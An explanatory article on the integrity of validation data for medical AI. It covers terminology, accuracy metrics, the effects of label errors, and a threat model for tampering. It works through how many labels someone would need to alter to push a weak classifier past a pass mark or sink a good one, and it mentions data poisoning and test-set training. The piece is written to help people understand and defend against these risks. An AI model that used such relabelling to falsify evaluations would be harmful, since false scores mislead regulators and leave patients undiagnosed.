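# The integrity of validation datasets and related resources in medical AI security

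## What validation data is and what integrity means

A medical AI system is a computer program that has learned from past patients' records to do a clinical task, such as finding pneumonia on a chest X-ray. Before selling one, the manufacturer tests the finished system on patients whose condition is already established and counts how often it is right. These cases are the validation data. Regulators and hospitals rely heavily on the resulting score because nobody can tell whether a neural network will work by inspecting its internal numbers.

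The score is therefore only as reliable as the validation data. It would look ordinary even if an intruder had altered the cases, a supplier had invented some of them, or the developers had seen them in advance. There is little evidence of deliberate attacks on clinical validation data, but much stronger evidence that such data is often unreliable even when no attacker is involved.

### From training to final validation

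Suppose a company builds a classifier that flags chest X-rays showing pneumonia. It obtains 120,000 X-rays from four hospitals, each labeled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". It divides them by patient into 100,000 for training and 20,000 for tuning. It then collects 1,000 more X-rays from three other hospitals and sets them aside under restricted access.

Training uses the 100,000 X-rays. A program runs an X-ray through the model, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) to bring the output a little closer to the label. It repeats this many times over the whole set. By the end the model does very well on those X-rays, but this is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones, because a model can partly memorise the images it trained on.

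The company uses the 20,000 X-rays for tuning. It trains perhaps twenty versions of the model with different designs and settings, runs them all on these images and keeps the best. The model gives each X-ray a number between 0 and 1, and the company also picks the threshold at which the system raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more pneumonia but produces more false alarms. The tuning images don't change the model's weights directly, but they affect which version and threshold the company chooses. The chosen version did best partly by luck on those particular images, so its tuning score probably overstates how well it will do on the next patients.

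For final validation, the company freezes the system, including its threshold, then unlocks the 1,000 X-rays and runs the system on them. These X-rays come from other hospitals so that they are less likely to share quirks with the training images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) that if one instrument produced all the images of diseased patients, a model can learn to recognise the instrument instead of the disease. If the validation images had the same quirk, the model would score well despite this fault.

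The separation is also easy to lose. If the company dislikes its result, changes the threshold and tests on the same 1,000 X-rays again, it has used those X-rays as tuning data, even if they are still labeled validation data.

### The two meanings of "validation"

Machine-learning engineers commonly call the 20,000 tuning images the "validation set" and the 1,000 locked images the "test set", while regulators reserve "validation" for the judgement of the finished device. Both usages can appear within a few lines of each other. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, by Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes a training session made up of alternating "training and validation phases", and then says that the developer validates the result on an independent test set. The meaning is clear in context there, but a sales brochure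 that reports "validation on 20,000 images" leaves it unclear whether the images were used to tune the model or to test the finished device.

In its January 2025 draft, the FDA keeps the regulatory meaning of "validation" and asks manufacturers not to use the word for training or tuning in a marketing submission, the file of evidence a company sends in order to sell a device. It uses "development" for training, tuning and the developer's internal testing, and "test data" for the data used afterwards. The FDA reserves the word because US device rules already defined validation as confirmation, by examination and objective evidence, that the requirements for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled. Tuning cannot supply that confirmation because the device is still changing.

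The definition has since changed. According to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a rewritten quality rule took effect on February 2, 2026. The eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, provides the rule's text in *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024). The rule no longer contains the old wording and takes its definitions mainly from two international standards, ISO 13485 and ISO 9000. The ISO 9000 wording appears in *validation* (2024) in Electropedia, an online engineering vocabulary, and requires objective evidence that the requirements for a specific intended use or application "have been fulfilled". It omits the word "consistently", but this may not matter much, since the FDA's draft separately describes validation as including proof that a device can meet its performance specifications consistently. The FDA still listed that document as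 a draft in July 2026, and its recommendations are not binding. Both the old and new wording require objective evidence tied to an intended use, which a tuning score does not provide.

Hospitals also use the word "validation" in other ways. The Norwegian Directorate of Health distinguishes internal validation, done by the developer, from external validation, done by an independent party. It also distinguishes technical validation, which happens during development and is therefore close to tuning, from clinical validation, which tests the finished model in a clinical setting. Any of these may use existing records or new patients.

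From here on, validation data means cases kept out of development and used to evaluate the finished system, no matter who evaluates it. Tuning data means the cases developers use to choose settings.

### Scoring against a reference standard

To mark the classifier right or wrong, the company needs an answer for each of the 1,000 patients. That answer is the reference standard, which the FDA describes as the "best available representative truth" about a patient's condition. Engineers often call it the ground truth, and clinicians often call it the gold standard. For pneumonia, it might come from a CT scan, or from the majority verdict of three radiologists who read each X-ray without seeing one another's answers.

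The reference standard is the best available measurement, but it still has an error rate. Radiologists disagree over faint shadows, some patients never have the CT scan, and a panel's majority can be wrong. Validation metrics are calculated as if the reference standard were always correct.

Suppose the reference standard finds pneumonia in 100 of the 1,000 patients, and the classifier performs as follows.

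| | Pneumonia by the reference standard | No pneumonia by the reference standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the X-ray | 90 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 135 |
| System clears the X-ray | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the system flags:

true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 90 / 100 = 90%.

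Specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears:

true negatives / (true negatives + false positives) = 855 / 900 = 95%.

Prevalence is the share of all the patients who have the disease, here 100 / 1,000 = 10%.

Two separate figures are needed because the proportion of all cases a system gets right can be high even when the system detects no disease. That proportion is 94.5% here, but a program that cleared every X-ray would score 90% on the same patients, with a sensitivity of zero.

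Prevalence is a property of the patients, not the system, but it largely determines how likely a flag is to be correct. In the table, 90 of the 135 flagged patients have pneumonia, or two in three. At a clinic where only 1% of patients have the disease, the same classifier, with the same 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would flag 90 of the 100 ill patients in a group of 10,000 and 495 of the 9,900 others. Only 90 of those 585 flags, about 15%, would be correct. Sensitivity and specificity may well differ between the two places, however, since the classifier would probably miss more cases at a clinic that sees milder pneumonia.

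The table also shows how much a few labels can affect the results. The set has only 100 diseased patients, so each one the system misses lowers its sensitivity by one percentage point, even though the dataset as a whole looks large.

### Integrity within the security triad

Security specialists usually divide information security into three goals: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The US security rule for health data defines each of them (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). Confidentiality means that unauthorised people or processes do not have access to data, and availability means that an authorised person can access and use data on demand. Integrity means that data "have not been altered or destroyed in an unauthorized manner". A copy of the rule at FindLaw, a legal reference site, had the same wording in June 2026.

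Confidentiality, integrity and availability all apply to the locked X-rays. If someone changes labels in the file, integrity has failed. If a server fault makes the file inaccessible when the manufacturer issues an update, availability has failed, because nobody can repeat the test on the new version. Confidentiality normally protects patients from strangers, but validation data should also be kept from the system's own developers, even those entitled to handle patient records.

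Sources differ on how much "integrity" should cover. Berghoff and colleagues ask for data that is complete and correct as well as free from tampering. ATIS's *integrity*, a glossary entry from a telecommunications standards body, gives a broad sense that includes logical correctness and consistency, and a narrower one, used in formal security work, that means protection against unauthorised modification or destruction. NIST's *integrity*, from the US standards institute's security glossary, falls between these two senses. It includes authenticity, meaning that data comes from where it is supposed to come from, and non-repudiation, meaning that whoever changed the data cannot later deny it.

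The most useful definition of integrity for validation data is close to NIST's. Data has integrity when it is what it is said to be and nobody has changed it without authority. The first condition is needed to rule out fabrication. If a supplier invents 200 patients and never changes the file afterwards, the file still meets the narrowest definition, which prohibits only unauthorized changes.

Correctness is better left out of the definition of integrity because different checks find different faults. Comparing a file's cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if any part of the file changes) with an earlier one can reveal that the file was altered, but not that a radiologist misread an X-ray when labelling it. A hospital told that a dataset's integrity has been verified would be mistaken to take this to mean that the labels are right.

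### Where integrity ends

An unaltered file can still contain wrong labels. Suppose the three radiologists read the X-rays too quickly and missed many cases of early pneumonia. The company sealed their answers that evening, and nobody has touched the file since. The file has integrity but lacks accuracy, the agreement of its labels with the patients' true condition. Berghoff and colleagues point out that even with a trusted source, nobody can be sure that a dataset is correct or that no one attacked it before it arrived. They cite work in which wrong labels made up as much as 30% of a dataset.

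Whether a file has integrity also depends on its documentation. If the documentation lists every label as confirmed by a CT scan, but no patient had one, integrity has failed because the data does not match its description.

A dataset can be correct but come from the wrong population. Suppose all the labels are right and the file is untouched, but the patients were severely ill adults in large teaching hospitals, and the buyer runs a rural clinic with older X-ray machines. The data lacks representativeness, the match between the cases and the patients on whom the system will be used. The Norwegian Directorate of Health warns hospitals that a CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the European Economic Area, does not necessarily mean that an AI system will perform well on their patients, equipment or examination protocols. The Directorate wants organisations to test with their own representative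 data.

Whether a dataset is representative depends on its intended use. The same 1,000 X-rays could suit another teaching hospital very well, but nobody could tell that from the file alone. Integrity depends on the file and its history, so it stays the same whoever buys the product.

A validation dataset can have correct labels, suitable patients and intact files but still lack independence, which is the separation between the validation cases and the making of the system. This happens, for example, if an engineer had a copy during tuning and used it to choose among twenty versions of the system. The FDA states in its glossary of digital health terms that test data for medical products should be independent of the data used for training and tuning.

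This is perhaps the hardest of these faults to detect from the data, because the data itself is sound. The problem is that the company behind one particular system has already seen the X-rays. A rival company that had never seen them could still use them for a fair test. In terms of the triad, this is a lapse of confidentiality, so a security team that checks only for altered files will miss it.

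Months later, a radiologist notices that patient 412, labelled "no pneumonia", had a CT scan that plainly showed it. She corrects the label in the spreadsheet without recording the change. This makes the dataset more accurate but damages its integrity. She had permission to open the file, but nobody had authorised the edit, and the short definition in Sinclair Community College's *Integrity* explicitly covers unauthorised changes by authorised users. Anyone who later compares the file with its old fingerprint will find a mismatch and be unable to tell her correction from sabotage.

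Label corrections can bias a validation score in the product's favour even when each one is accurate and made honestly, because people tend to recheck the labels that the classifier disagrees with. In the table above, the classifier and the reference standard disagree on 55 of 1,000 patients. Suppose a reviewer goes through those 55, finds 11 labels that are wrong and corrects them. The classifier's errors fall from 55 to 44, but nobody has looked at the other 945 patients, where the classifier and the label agree and may sometimes both be wrong. Without a record of the corrections, nobody can discover that this happened.

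The missing record is part of the dataset's provenance, which covers where the data came from, who collected it and what anyone has done to it since. If the radiologist had logged the change with her name, the date, the CT finding and a new version number, under a procedure that allowed such corrections, the dataset would have kept its integrity. But provenance and integrity are different. If a file has sat unaltered for ten years and everyone has forgotten which hospital it came from, its integrity is probably sound, but nobody can demonstrate it. A dataset can also have a meticulous record and still be full of misread X-rays.

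### What else the score depends on

A validation result also depends on things other than the cases and their labels, which can be called dependent resources. They include the scoring code that counts true and false positives, the software that prepares each image, the model file under test and any clinical guidelines the system looks up before answering. Berghoff and colleagues describe supply chains of data, pre-trained models and programming frameworks, any of which can affect a system's security. An error in the scoring code could make the classifier in the table appear to have 95% sensitivity even if all 1,000 X-rays and labels were exactly as the hospitals supplied them.

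## What corrupted validation data does to results and to patients

Suppose the company tests a weaker pneumonia classifier on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia. It flags 80 of those 100 and clears 810 of the 900 healthy patients, so its true sensitivity is 80% and its true specificity is 90%. The company set a pass mark of 85% sensitivity before the test, so the classifier should fail. The FDA's draft guidance recommends setting such success criteria in advance and justifying them on clinical grounds.

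A few wrong labels are enough to change that outcome. The deliberate changes described below are hypothetical, but researchers have measured how accidental labelling mistakes affect real scores.

### How six labels turn a fail into a pass

Somebody with access to the label file changes six entries to "no pneumonia". All six patients have pneumonia that the classifier missed.

| | Correct labels | After six changes |
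|---|---|---|
| Labelled diseased, flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Labelled diseased, cleared | 20 | 14 |
| Labelled healthy, flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Labelled healthy, cleared | 810 | 816 |
| Sensitivity | 80 / 100 = 80% | 80 / 94 = 85.1% |
| Specificity | 810 / 900 = 90% | 816 / 906 = 90.1% |

The classifier now passes, although only 0.6% of the labels have changed and the model has not. Specificity also rises slightly, because each changed label turns a false negative into a true negative.

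The number of labels needed for any pass mark follows from the definition of sensitivity. If D patients have the disease, the system flags T of them and someone relabels k of the missed ones as healthy, the measured sensitivity is T / (D − k). To reach a pass mark m,

k ≥ D − T / m.

Here the formula gives 100 − 80 / 0.85 = 5.9, so six labels are enough. A pass mark of 90% would take 12, and one of 95% would take 16. The number of healthy patients doesn't appear in the formula, so a company can't protect its sensitivity figure by adding more of them.

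The number of changes needed depends on which patients are relabelled. If someone instead relabelled healthy patients whom the classifier had wrongly flagged, so that false alarms became correct detections, it would take 34 changes to reach 85%. To get there with fewer changes, they would need to know which patients the system missed.

Some tests are stricter and require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to reach the pass mark. A different 100 patients would have produced a slightly different sensitivity, and the interval is the range of true sensitivities reasonably compatible with the result. After six changes the classifier has caught 80 of 94, but the interval (by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions) starts at 76.5%, so the classifier fails the stricter test. Passing takes 14 changes, which raise the measured sensitivity to 80 / 86 = 93.0% and the lower limit to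 85.6%, just above the 85% pass mark.

This extra margin shrinks as the test gets larger. With 1,000 diseased patients, of whom the system catches 800, 59 changes would raise the measured sensitivity to 85%, and 84 would raise the lower limit to 85%. The interval also accounts only for chance in the choice of patients, not for wrong labels.

### Errors that have nothing to do with the system

Six random labeling errors would have had the opposite effect. Nine in ten of the patients are healthy, so on average 5.4 of the six errors would label a healthy patient as diseased. The classifier would clear most of those patients, and each one it cleared would count as a missed case, so its measured sensitivity would fall to about 76%. The chance that six random errors would all fall on pneumonia patients the classifier had missed is about one in 35 billion.

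Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives the general formula for label errors that are independent of the system's errors. Independent here means that, among patients with the same true condition, the system is no more likely to be wrong about those with wrong labels. In slightly different notation,

apparent sensitivity = [D × a × Se + H × (1 − b) × (1 − Sp)] / [D × a + H × (1 − b)].

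D and H are the numbers of truly diseased and truly healthy patients, and Se and Sp are the system's true sensitivity and specificity. The share of diseased patients labelled correctly is a, and the share of healthy patients labelled correctly is b. The denominator is the number of patients labelled diseased, rightly or wrongly, and the numerator is the number of those patients the system flags.

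Suppose all 100 diseased patients are labeled correctly, but 2% of the 900 healthy ones, or 18 people, are labeled as diseased. The classifier flags 10% of healthy people, so it flags 1.8 of these 18 on average, and its apparent sensitivity is (80 + 1.8) / (100 + 18) = 69.3%. Errors in 1.8% of all the labels have lowered measured sensitivity by more than ten points from its true value of 80%.

The same 2% error among the diseased patients barely changes the measured results. It moves two of them into the healthy group. The classifier catches 80% of diseased patients whether or not they are mislabelled, so measured sensitivity stays at 80%, and specificity falls only from 90% to 89.8%. Errors among healthy patients have a much larger effect because there are nine times as many healthy patients, so mislabelling a small percentage of them enlarges the diseased group considerably.

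Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, studied this effect when language models extract labels from old radiology reports, a practice that is becoming common in radiology. They simulated 10,000 patients at several levels of prevalence. At 10% prevalence, a perfect diagnostic system appeared to have a sensitivity of only about 53% when the labels were right for 90% of healthy patients. (Their abstract attaches this figure to labels with 95% specificity, but the formula gives 69% in that case.) At 90% prevalence, the perfect system appeared to have a specificity of only about 53% when the labels missed 10% of diseased patients.

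If the label error rates are known, Sherwin's equations can be reversed to recover the true figures, but the answer depends heavily on those rates. In his worked example, a test has an apparent sensitivity of 76%. The corrected figure is 91% if the reference standard is assumed to have 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, but 85% if it is assumed to have 75% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The correction also fails if the errors aren't independent.

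### Errors that match the system's own

Label errors are often not independent of the classifier's errors, because images that are hard for a classifier tend to be hard for people too. Suppose a classifier catches 80 of 100 pneumonia patients, a true sensitivity of 80%. The radiologist who labels the X-rays overlooks the same faint shadows in ten of the 20 patients it misses and labels them healthy. The measured sensitivity rises to 80 / 90 = 88.9%. If she had mislabelled ten typical pneumonia patients instead, the classifier would have caught about eight of them, and the measured sensitivity would have stayed at about 72 / 90 = 80%. Her honest mistakes inflate the result as much as deliberately relabelling the same ten patients would.

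*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example from laboratory testing. The evaluated test has a true sensitivity of 80%, and the reference test detects only half of typhoid patients. The measured sensitivity is still 80% if the two tests miss patients independently, but it rises to 96% if their results in typhoid patients have a moderate correlation of 0.4.

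Label errors can even make a useless system look good. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) simulated a classifier no better than a coin toss and scored it against labels that were wrong for 30% of cases, all of which the classifier also got wrong. The classifier was wrong on 50% of cases, but its answers matched the wrong labels on 30%, so it disagreed with the labels on only 20% and appeared to be 80% accurate. Foody notes that when the two sets of errors are less strongly correlated, the score can be too high or too low.

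Some validation studies build this problem into their design. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* tested an AI system that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, on CT scans. When the AI and the original radiology report agreed, the researchers treated their shared answer as correct. They sent only the disagreements to expert readers, who could see the AI's output. If both the AI and the radiologist missed a clot, the researchers therefore scored both as correct. The FDA's draft asks manufacturers to describe how they keep the device's output from the people who set the reference standard. Doing so would at least have prevented the expert readers from seeing the AI's output.

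The choice of reference standard can greatly change measured accuracy, even when nobody has made a careless mistake. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* compares two evaluations of one family of dental AI products that look for inflammation at the root of a tooth. Sensitivity was 92.3% when the reference standard was two people's readings of the same X-rays the AI read, and 47.9% when it was a three-dimensional CT scan, which shows lesions that a flat X-ray can hide. The first evaluation covered only 60 teeth, and the two evaluations differed in other ways, so the reference standard probably explains only part of the gap.

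The choice of reference standard doesn't always change measured accuracy much. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* pooled studies of AI that finds broken bones and obtained a sensitivity of 92% where at least two experts had set the reference standard and 90% where researchers had used other methods. The difference may be small because fractures are easier to agree on than other findings. The comparison also can't rule out errors that the AI shares with both kinds of reference standard.

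### Missing cases, copied cases and a corrupted subgroup

Deleting the six missed patients raises sensitivity to 80 / 94, the same as relabelling them does. Deletion leaves no wrong label for a later reviewer to find, but it reduces the patient count to 994.

A quality filter can have the same effect and be harder to notice. Suppose 20 of the 100 pneumonia patients have blurred X-rays, and the classifier finds 8 of those 20 and 72 of the other 80. If the company drops blurred images before scoring, the sensitivity is 72 / 80 = 90%. That figure is fair if the product refuses blurred images in use and the company reports how many it refused. If the product reads blurred images in use, its sensitivity is (8 + 72) / 100 = 80%, ten points lower than the company's figure.

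Copying every case has a subtler effect, making the result look more precise without changing the sensitivity. If every patient appears four times, the classifier catches 320 of 400 and its sensitivity is still 80%, but the 95% interval narrows from 71–87% to 76–84% because the calculation counts each copy as a separate patient. This can change the outcome of a test that uses the lower limit. A better classifier that caught 90 of 100 patients would fail with a lower limit of 82.6%, but would pass with 86.7% if every patient appeared four times. Copying only the patients whom the classifier catches raises the sensitivity too. In the running example, 34 such copies would raise it from 80% to 85.1%.

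Corruption confined to one group of patients can be nearly invisible in the overall score. Suppose 20 of the 100 pneumonia patients are over 80. The classifier finds 10 of these 20 (50% sensitivity) and 70 of the 80 younger patients (87.5%). If someone relabels six of the older patients it missed as not having pneumonia, sensitivity in the older group rises to 10 / 14, or 71%. These six changes lift the product over its pass mark and hide more than half of the gap between the groups.

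In its draft, the FDA warns that acceptable performance in some subgroups can mask poor performance in others, and it asks for results by subgroup, including age, sex, race, ethnicity, clinical site and equipment. But it doesn't require enough patients in each subgroup for a statistically firm result unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that group. In a subgroup of 20 patients, one wrong label can change the measured accuracy by five percentage points.

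Unintentional errors can also be concentrated in one group of patients. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, describes two ways this can distort results. If doctors have tended to underdiagnose a disease in one group, a system that correctly detects it there will seem to raise false alarms, while a system that has learned the doctors' habit will seem accurate. Both effects bias the score towards the system that is worse for those patients.

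### What happened when researchers corrected real labels

The most informative medical study is on diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. In *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) ran an AI system on 736,083 retinal photographs that trained graders in a Chinese national screening programme had already labelled. Measured against those labels, the system had a sensitivity of 79.6%, compared with 92.5% for its original version in earlier validation.

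The researchers then gave a sample of the photographs on which the AI and the graders disagreed to ophthalmologists who knew neither answer. Of 880 photographs that the graders had called positive and the AI negative, the ophthalmologists agreed with the AI on 63.6%. Of 2,710 that the graders had called negative and the AI positive, they agreed with the AI on 5.2%. Applied to the whole dataset, these rates imply that about 8,900 labels, or 1.2%, were wrong. After correction, the system's estimated sensitivity was 92.1%, and its specificity rose only slightly, from 91.6% to 92.1%.

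This matches the formula. Only 6.2% of the photographs had positive labels, so a few thousand healthy eyes mislabeled as positive were enough to lower sensitivity sharply. Most often, graders had mistaken the appearance of very short-sighted eyes for retinopathy.

The corrected figure may be somewhat too high, though, because Wang and colleagues corrected only disagreements, which tends to favour the AI. They checked small samples of the agreements and found wrong labels in 2.5% of 200 shared positives and 0.1% of 1,000 shared negatives, which they considered too few to matter. Applying those rates to the full dataset lowers the sensitivity to about 90.5%. But the rate for negatives is based on a single mislabelled photograph, and the true rate could plausibly be over five times as high. With more than 630,000 shared negatives, that would mean around 3,500 diseased eyes that everyone missed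 and a sensitivity of about 85%. The direction of the finding is secure, but the size of the improvement is less certain than the published interval suggests. The researchers also left out 15% of the original photographs, which had failed quality control or had no label.

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a language model can read a patient's notes and calculate a clinical score, such as one for stroke risk. Its creators used GPT-4 to extract the facts behind many of the reference answers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) estimated that at least 27% of the 1,047 test answers were wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes. Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers, and 16 to 23 points higher against corrected ones.

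Most of the corrected answers came from another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which worked out each one five times. Physicians answered only 50 of the questions, chosen from those where the old and new answers differed most. They agreed with the new answer on 37 and the old one on 10. This is good evidence that the old answers were worse, but the corrected scores still partly measure how often AI models agree with one another. Ye and colleagues also dropped 160 questions on which Gemini's five attempts didn't produce a consistent answer, which probably removed many of the hardest ones.

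Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, checked the calculators behind the same test and fixed more than 20 errors, some of them in the medical formulas. The best model he tested scored 95–97%, and he attributes most of its remaining mistakes to faulty reference answers and ambiguous questions.

In both cases, correction raised the scores. Unintentional label errors seem to make good systems look bad more often than they make bad systems look good, at least when the errors are largely independent of the system. This is somewhat reassuring about safety, but underrating good systems also causes problems.

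### From a wrong score to missed patients

A programme screens 100,000 people with the classifier from the earlier example, which passed with six altered labels. Of these people, 1,000 (1%) have the disease. The planners believe the reported sensitivity of 85.1% and expect the system to miss about 149 patients (1,000 × 14 / 94), but it misses 200.

The difference of 51 measures the planners' mistake, not the harm to patients. The system would have missed those 200 people whatever its label file contained. The altered labels did harm by getting the system into use, so the harm depends on what the programme would have done otherwise. If it would have kept using human readers who catch 86% of cases, they would have missed 140 people, so 60 more patients missed a timely diagnosis because of the false score. If the alternative was no screening, the system still finds 800 people who would have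 gone undetected, although it also sends 9,900 healthy people for further tests. A late diagnosis also matters far more for some diseases than for others.

A false score can also affect later decisions, such as where to set the alert threshold. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* found that this choice involves the usual trade-off between false alarms and missed cancers in breast screening. Suppose a hospital wants as few false alarms as possible while keeping sensitivity at 85%. Using the altered labels, it raises the threshold until measured sensitivity falls to 85.1%, but true sensitivity is then only 80%. With correct labels, it would have stopped at a lower threshold and accepted more false alarms. Random errors have the opposite effect. If 18 healthy people are wrongly labelled diseased, the system must flag 101 of the 118 people labelled diseased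 to reach 85%, and the hospital may lower the threshold so far that staff receive a large number of needless alerts.

Corrupted validation data may also lead a hospital to buy the wrong product. Suppose system A catches 80 of 100 pneumonia patients and system B catches 83. If someone relabels as healthy six patients whom A missed and B caught, A's measured sensitivity becomes 80 / 94 = 85.1% and B's becomes 77 / 94 = 81.9%, so the better product looks worse. When both systems share a test set, label errors that are independent of their outputs are less dangerous to the comparison. If 2% of 900 healthy patients are wrongly labelled as diseased and both systems have 90% specificity, A's measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 69.3% and B's from 83% to 71.9%, so B still leads.

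Most evidence from outside medicine indicates that unintentional errors in validation data affect models' rankings less than their scores. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test in which language models predict how a program's running time grows, explains that a wrong label is wrong for every model, so much of its effect cancels when two models are compared. In simulations with 15% of labels corrupted, treating the errors as separate for each model overstated the uncertainty about the gap between two models by a factor of two to three. *Designing image segmentation studies* reaches a similar conclusion for software that outlines structures on medical images, except where the reference errors favour one program.

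*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured the effect on a collection of photographs that image classifiers often get wrong. Accepting corrected answers alongside the original ones raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points. The models' ranking changed much less, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90, meaning that roughly 19 of every 20 pairs of models kept their order. The 10.5-point gain should be interpreted with care because accepting additional answers can only raise a score. On one part of the collection, a model's accuracy rose by just one point because it lost credit for some answers while gaining it for others. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected a test of whether models can tell which objects are in a picture, and also found roughly stable rankings. This was despite a rise in the models' recall (sensitivity) and a fall in their precision, the share of their "yes" answers that were right.

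The errors don't cancel when a hospital compares figures from two brochures, because the manufacturers probably used different datasets. A product with a true sensitivity of 85% would score 73.6% on data with the 2% error above and rank below a product that scored an accurate 80% on other data. The errors also don't cancel when a system has to reach a pass mark, because its score is compared with a fixed number.

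The same problem arises when the classifier is updated. Suppose a new version catches 76 of the 100 patients, four fewer than the old one. If five of the patients it missed are relabelled as healthy, it scores 76 / 95 = 80%, and the company concludes that it is as good as the old version. In fact, it misses 40 more patients for every 100,000 people screened. Running both versions on the relabelled file would reveal the decline if the old version had also missed those five patients. But if the old version had caught all five, it would now score 75 / 95, or 78.9%, and appear worse than the new one.

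Finally, a wrong score can keep a good system out of use. If 2% of healthy patients are wrongly labelled diseased, a classifier whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 90% has a measured sensitivity of 77.8% and fails the 85% test. The retinopathy system could have been rejected in the same way, since its uncorrected score was 79.6%. The patients harmed by such a rejection are those whose disease the system would have found, which makes them hard to identify.

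### What a doctor or later monitoring can catch

Most imaging AI assists a doctor, who can in principle correct its mistakes. How much this helps depends on which images the doctor reads. If a radiologist reads all 100,000 X-rays herself and finds half of the 200 cases that the system missed, 100 remain undetected. She may find fewer than half, since the system's misses are likely to include many faint shadows that she would miss too. If she reads only the 10,700 X-rays that the system flags, she can dismiss many of the 9,900 false alarms but never sees any of the 200 misses. A hospital that buys AI to save reading time will be drawn to having radiologists read only the flagged X-rays, and an inflated sensitivity figure makes that practice look safer than it is.

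The FDA's draft describes reader studies, which compare doctors' performance with and without the AI, as the usual main test for devices that assist doctors with images. These studies are closer to real use than testing the system alone, but they also need a reference standard, so the same altered labels would distort them. If a doctor correctly spotted pneumonia in one of the six relabelled patients, the study would count it as a false alarm.

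Monitoring after launch usually looks for change, and a system that has caught 80% of cases since its first day shows none. To discover that the reported sensitivity of 85.1% was wrong, the hospital has to measure it again, which means finding the patients the system missed. About 2.2 in every 1,000 people it cleared have the disease, compared with the 1.7 expected from the reported figures. Rechecking 1,000 cleared people wouldn't be enough to detect that difference, and a reliable answer would require about 44,000.

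A disease registry could supply that information without extra tests by recording everyone later diagnosed elsewhere, but only after symptoms had brought the missed patients to a doctor. Monitoring records can also be corrupted. Staff are unlikely to notice the problem on their own. The FDA's draft notes that users may overlook changes in performance when a device is part of a highly automated process, or when it predicts a future condition and different professionals handle the follow-up. For example, a radiologist who clears a patient on the system's advice may never learn that another hospital diagnosed him a year later.

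## Why validation data is a security target and how it can be tampered with

Nobody has publicly confirmed a deliberate attack on a clinical validation set. The case for protecting these sets is based on reasoning about what an attacker could gain and on experiments with related attacks.

### The argument and its weak points

The argument has four premises:

1. People decide whether to clear, buy or update a medical AI system largely on its measured performance.
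2. That measurement depends on the validation data as much as on the system.
3. A score does not show whether anyone has altered the data behind it.
4. Some people have both access to the data and a motive to alter it.

If these premises are all true, altering validation data is a practical way to influence a decision, and a successful attempt could easily go unnoticed. It doesn't follow that anyone has tried.

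Hospitals usually consider price, reputation and compatibility with their software as well as measured performance, so a false score matters only where the true one would have led to a different decision. This is most likely when a product narrowly misses a pass mark. The weak pneumonia classifier, which catches 80 of 100 patients, needs six altered labels to reach 85%. One that caught only 50 would need 42, and somebody would be more likely to notice that many changes.

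A score depends on the labels as much as on the system's outputs. But to rescue a weak product by changing labels, an attacker would need to know which patients the system missed, and the label file doesn't show that. Sabotaging a good product takes less knowledge. Suppose a classifier catches 90 of 100 pneumonia patients and clears 95% of 900 healthy ones. If someone relabels six of the cleared healthy patients as diseased, its measured sensitivity falls from 90% to 90 / 106 = 84.9%, and it fails if the requirement is 85%. The saboteur doesn't need to see any outputs, because there is about a 74% chance that the classifier clears all of six healthy patients picked at random.

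The validation score alone doesn't reveal altered labels, so someone has to look for other evidence of tampering. An independent hospital might obtain a far lower score for the same model, or the file might no longer match a cryptographic hash recorded earlier.

The premise about motive is the most speculative. Access is easy to establish, because engineers, data managers and hospital staff handle these files as part of their jobs. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019), a study of tampering with hospital scans, lists falsifying research and sabotaging another company's research among an attacker's possible goals. Outside medicine, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites reports alleging that some developers of general-purpose AI models trained on test data to improve their rankings. These allegations concern a different industry, but a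 manufacturer whose product is about to fail has a similar incentive.

### Easier targets, monitoring and the absence of known attacks

One objection is that attackers have easier targets. A criminal can lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom, and someone who wants to harm a particular patient can alter that patient's scan. Someone who wants an AI system to fail can plant altered data in its training set, which is called data poisoning.

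This is probably right about most outsiders, but none of those attacks would get a weak product through its test. A dishonest company with that goal could alter labels, but it could also test repeatedly and report the best result, or find reasons to exclude patients who would lower the score. Those two methods are easier to excuse than a forged label, so they may well be more common. Still, changing six entries in a spreadsheet takes a few minutes and no knowledge of machine learning.

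Monitoring may not catch the error once the system is in use. Monitoring for changes would miss a system that had been weak from the start, and problems that appear after launch can take a long time to trace. Abtahi (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, estimates that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect a poisoned AI system. This figure is based on expert judgement, and nobody has measured the delay in a real attack. The article's estimates for individual scenarios range from 3–6 months for a system that schedules operating rooms to 3–5 years for one that allocates donor organs, where outcomes take years to appear.

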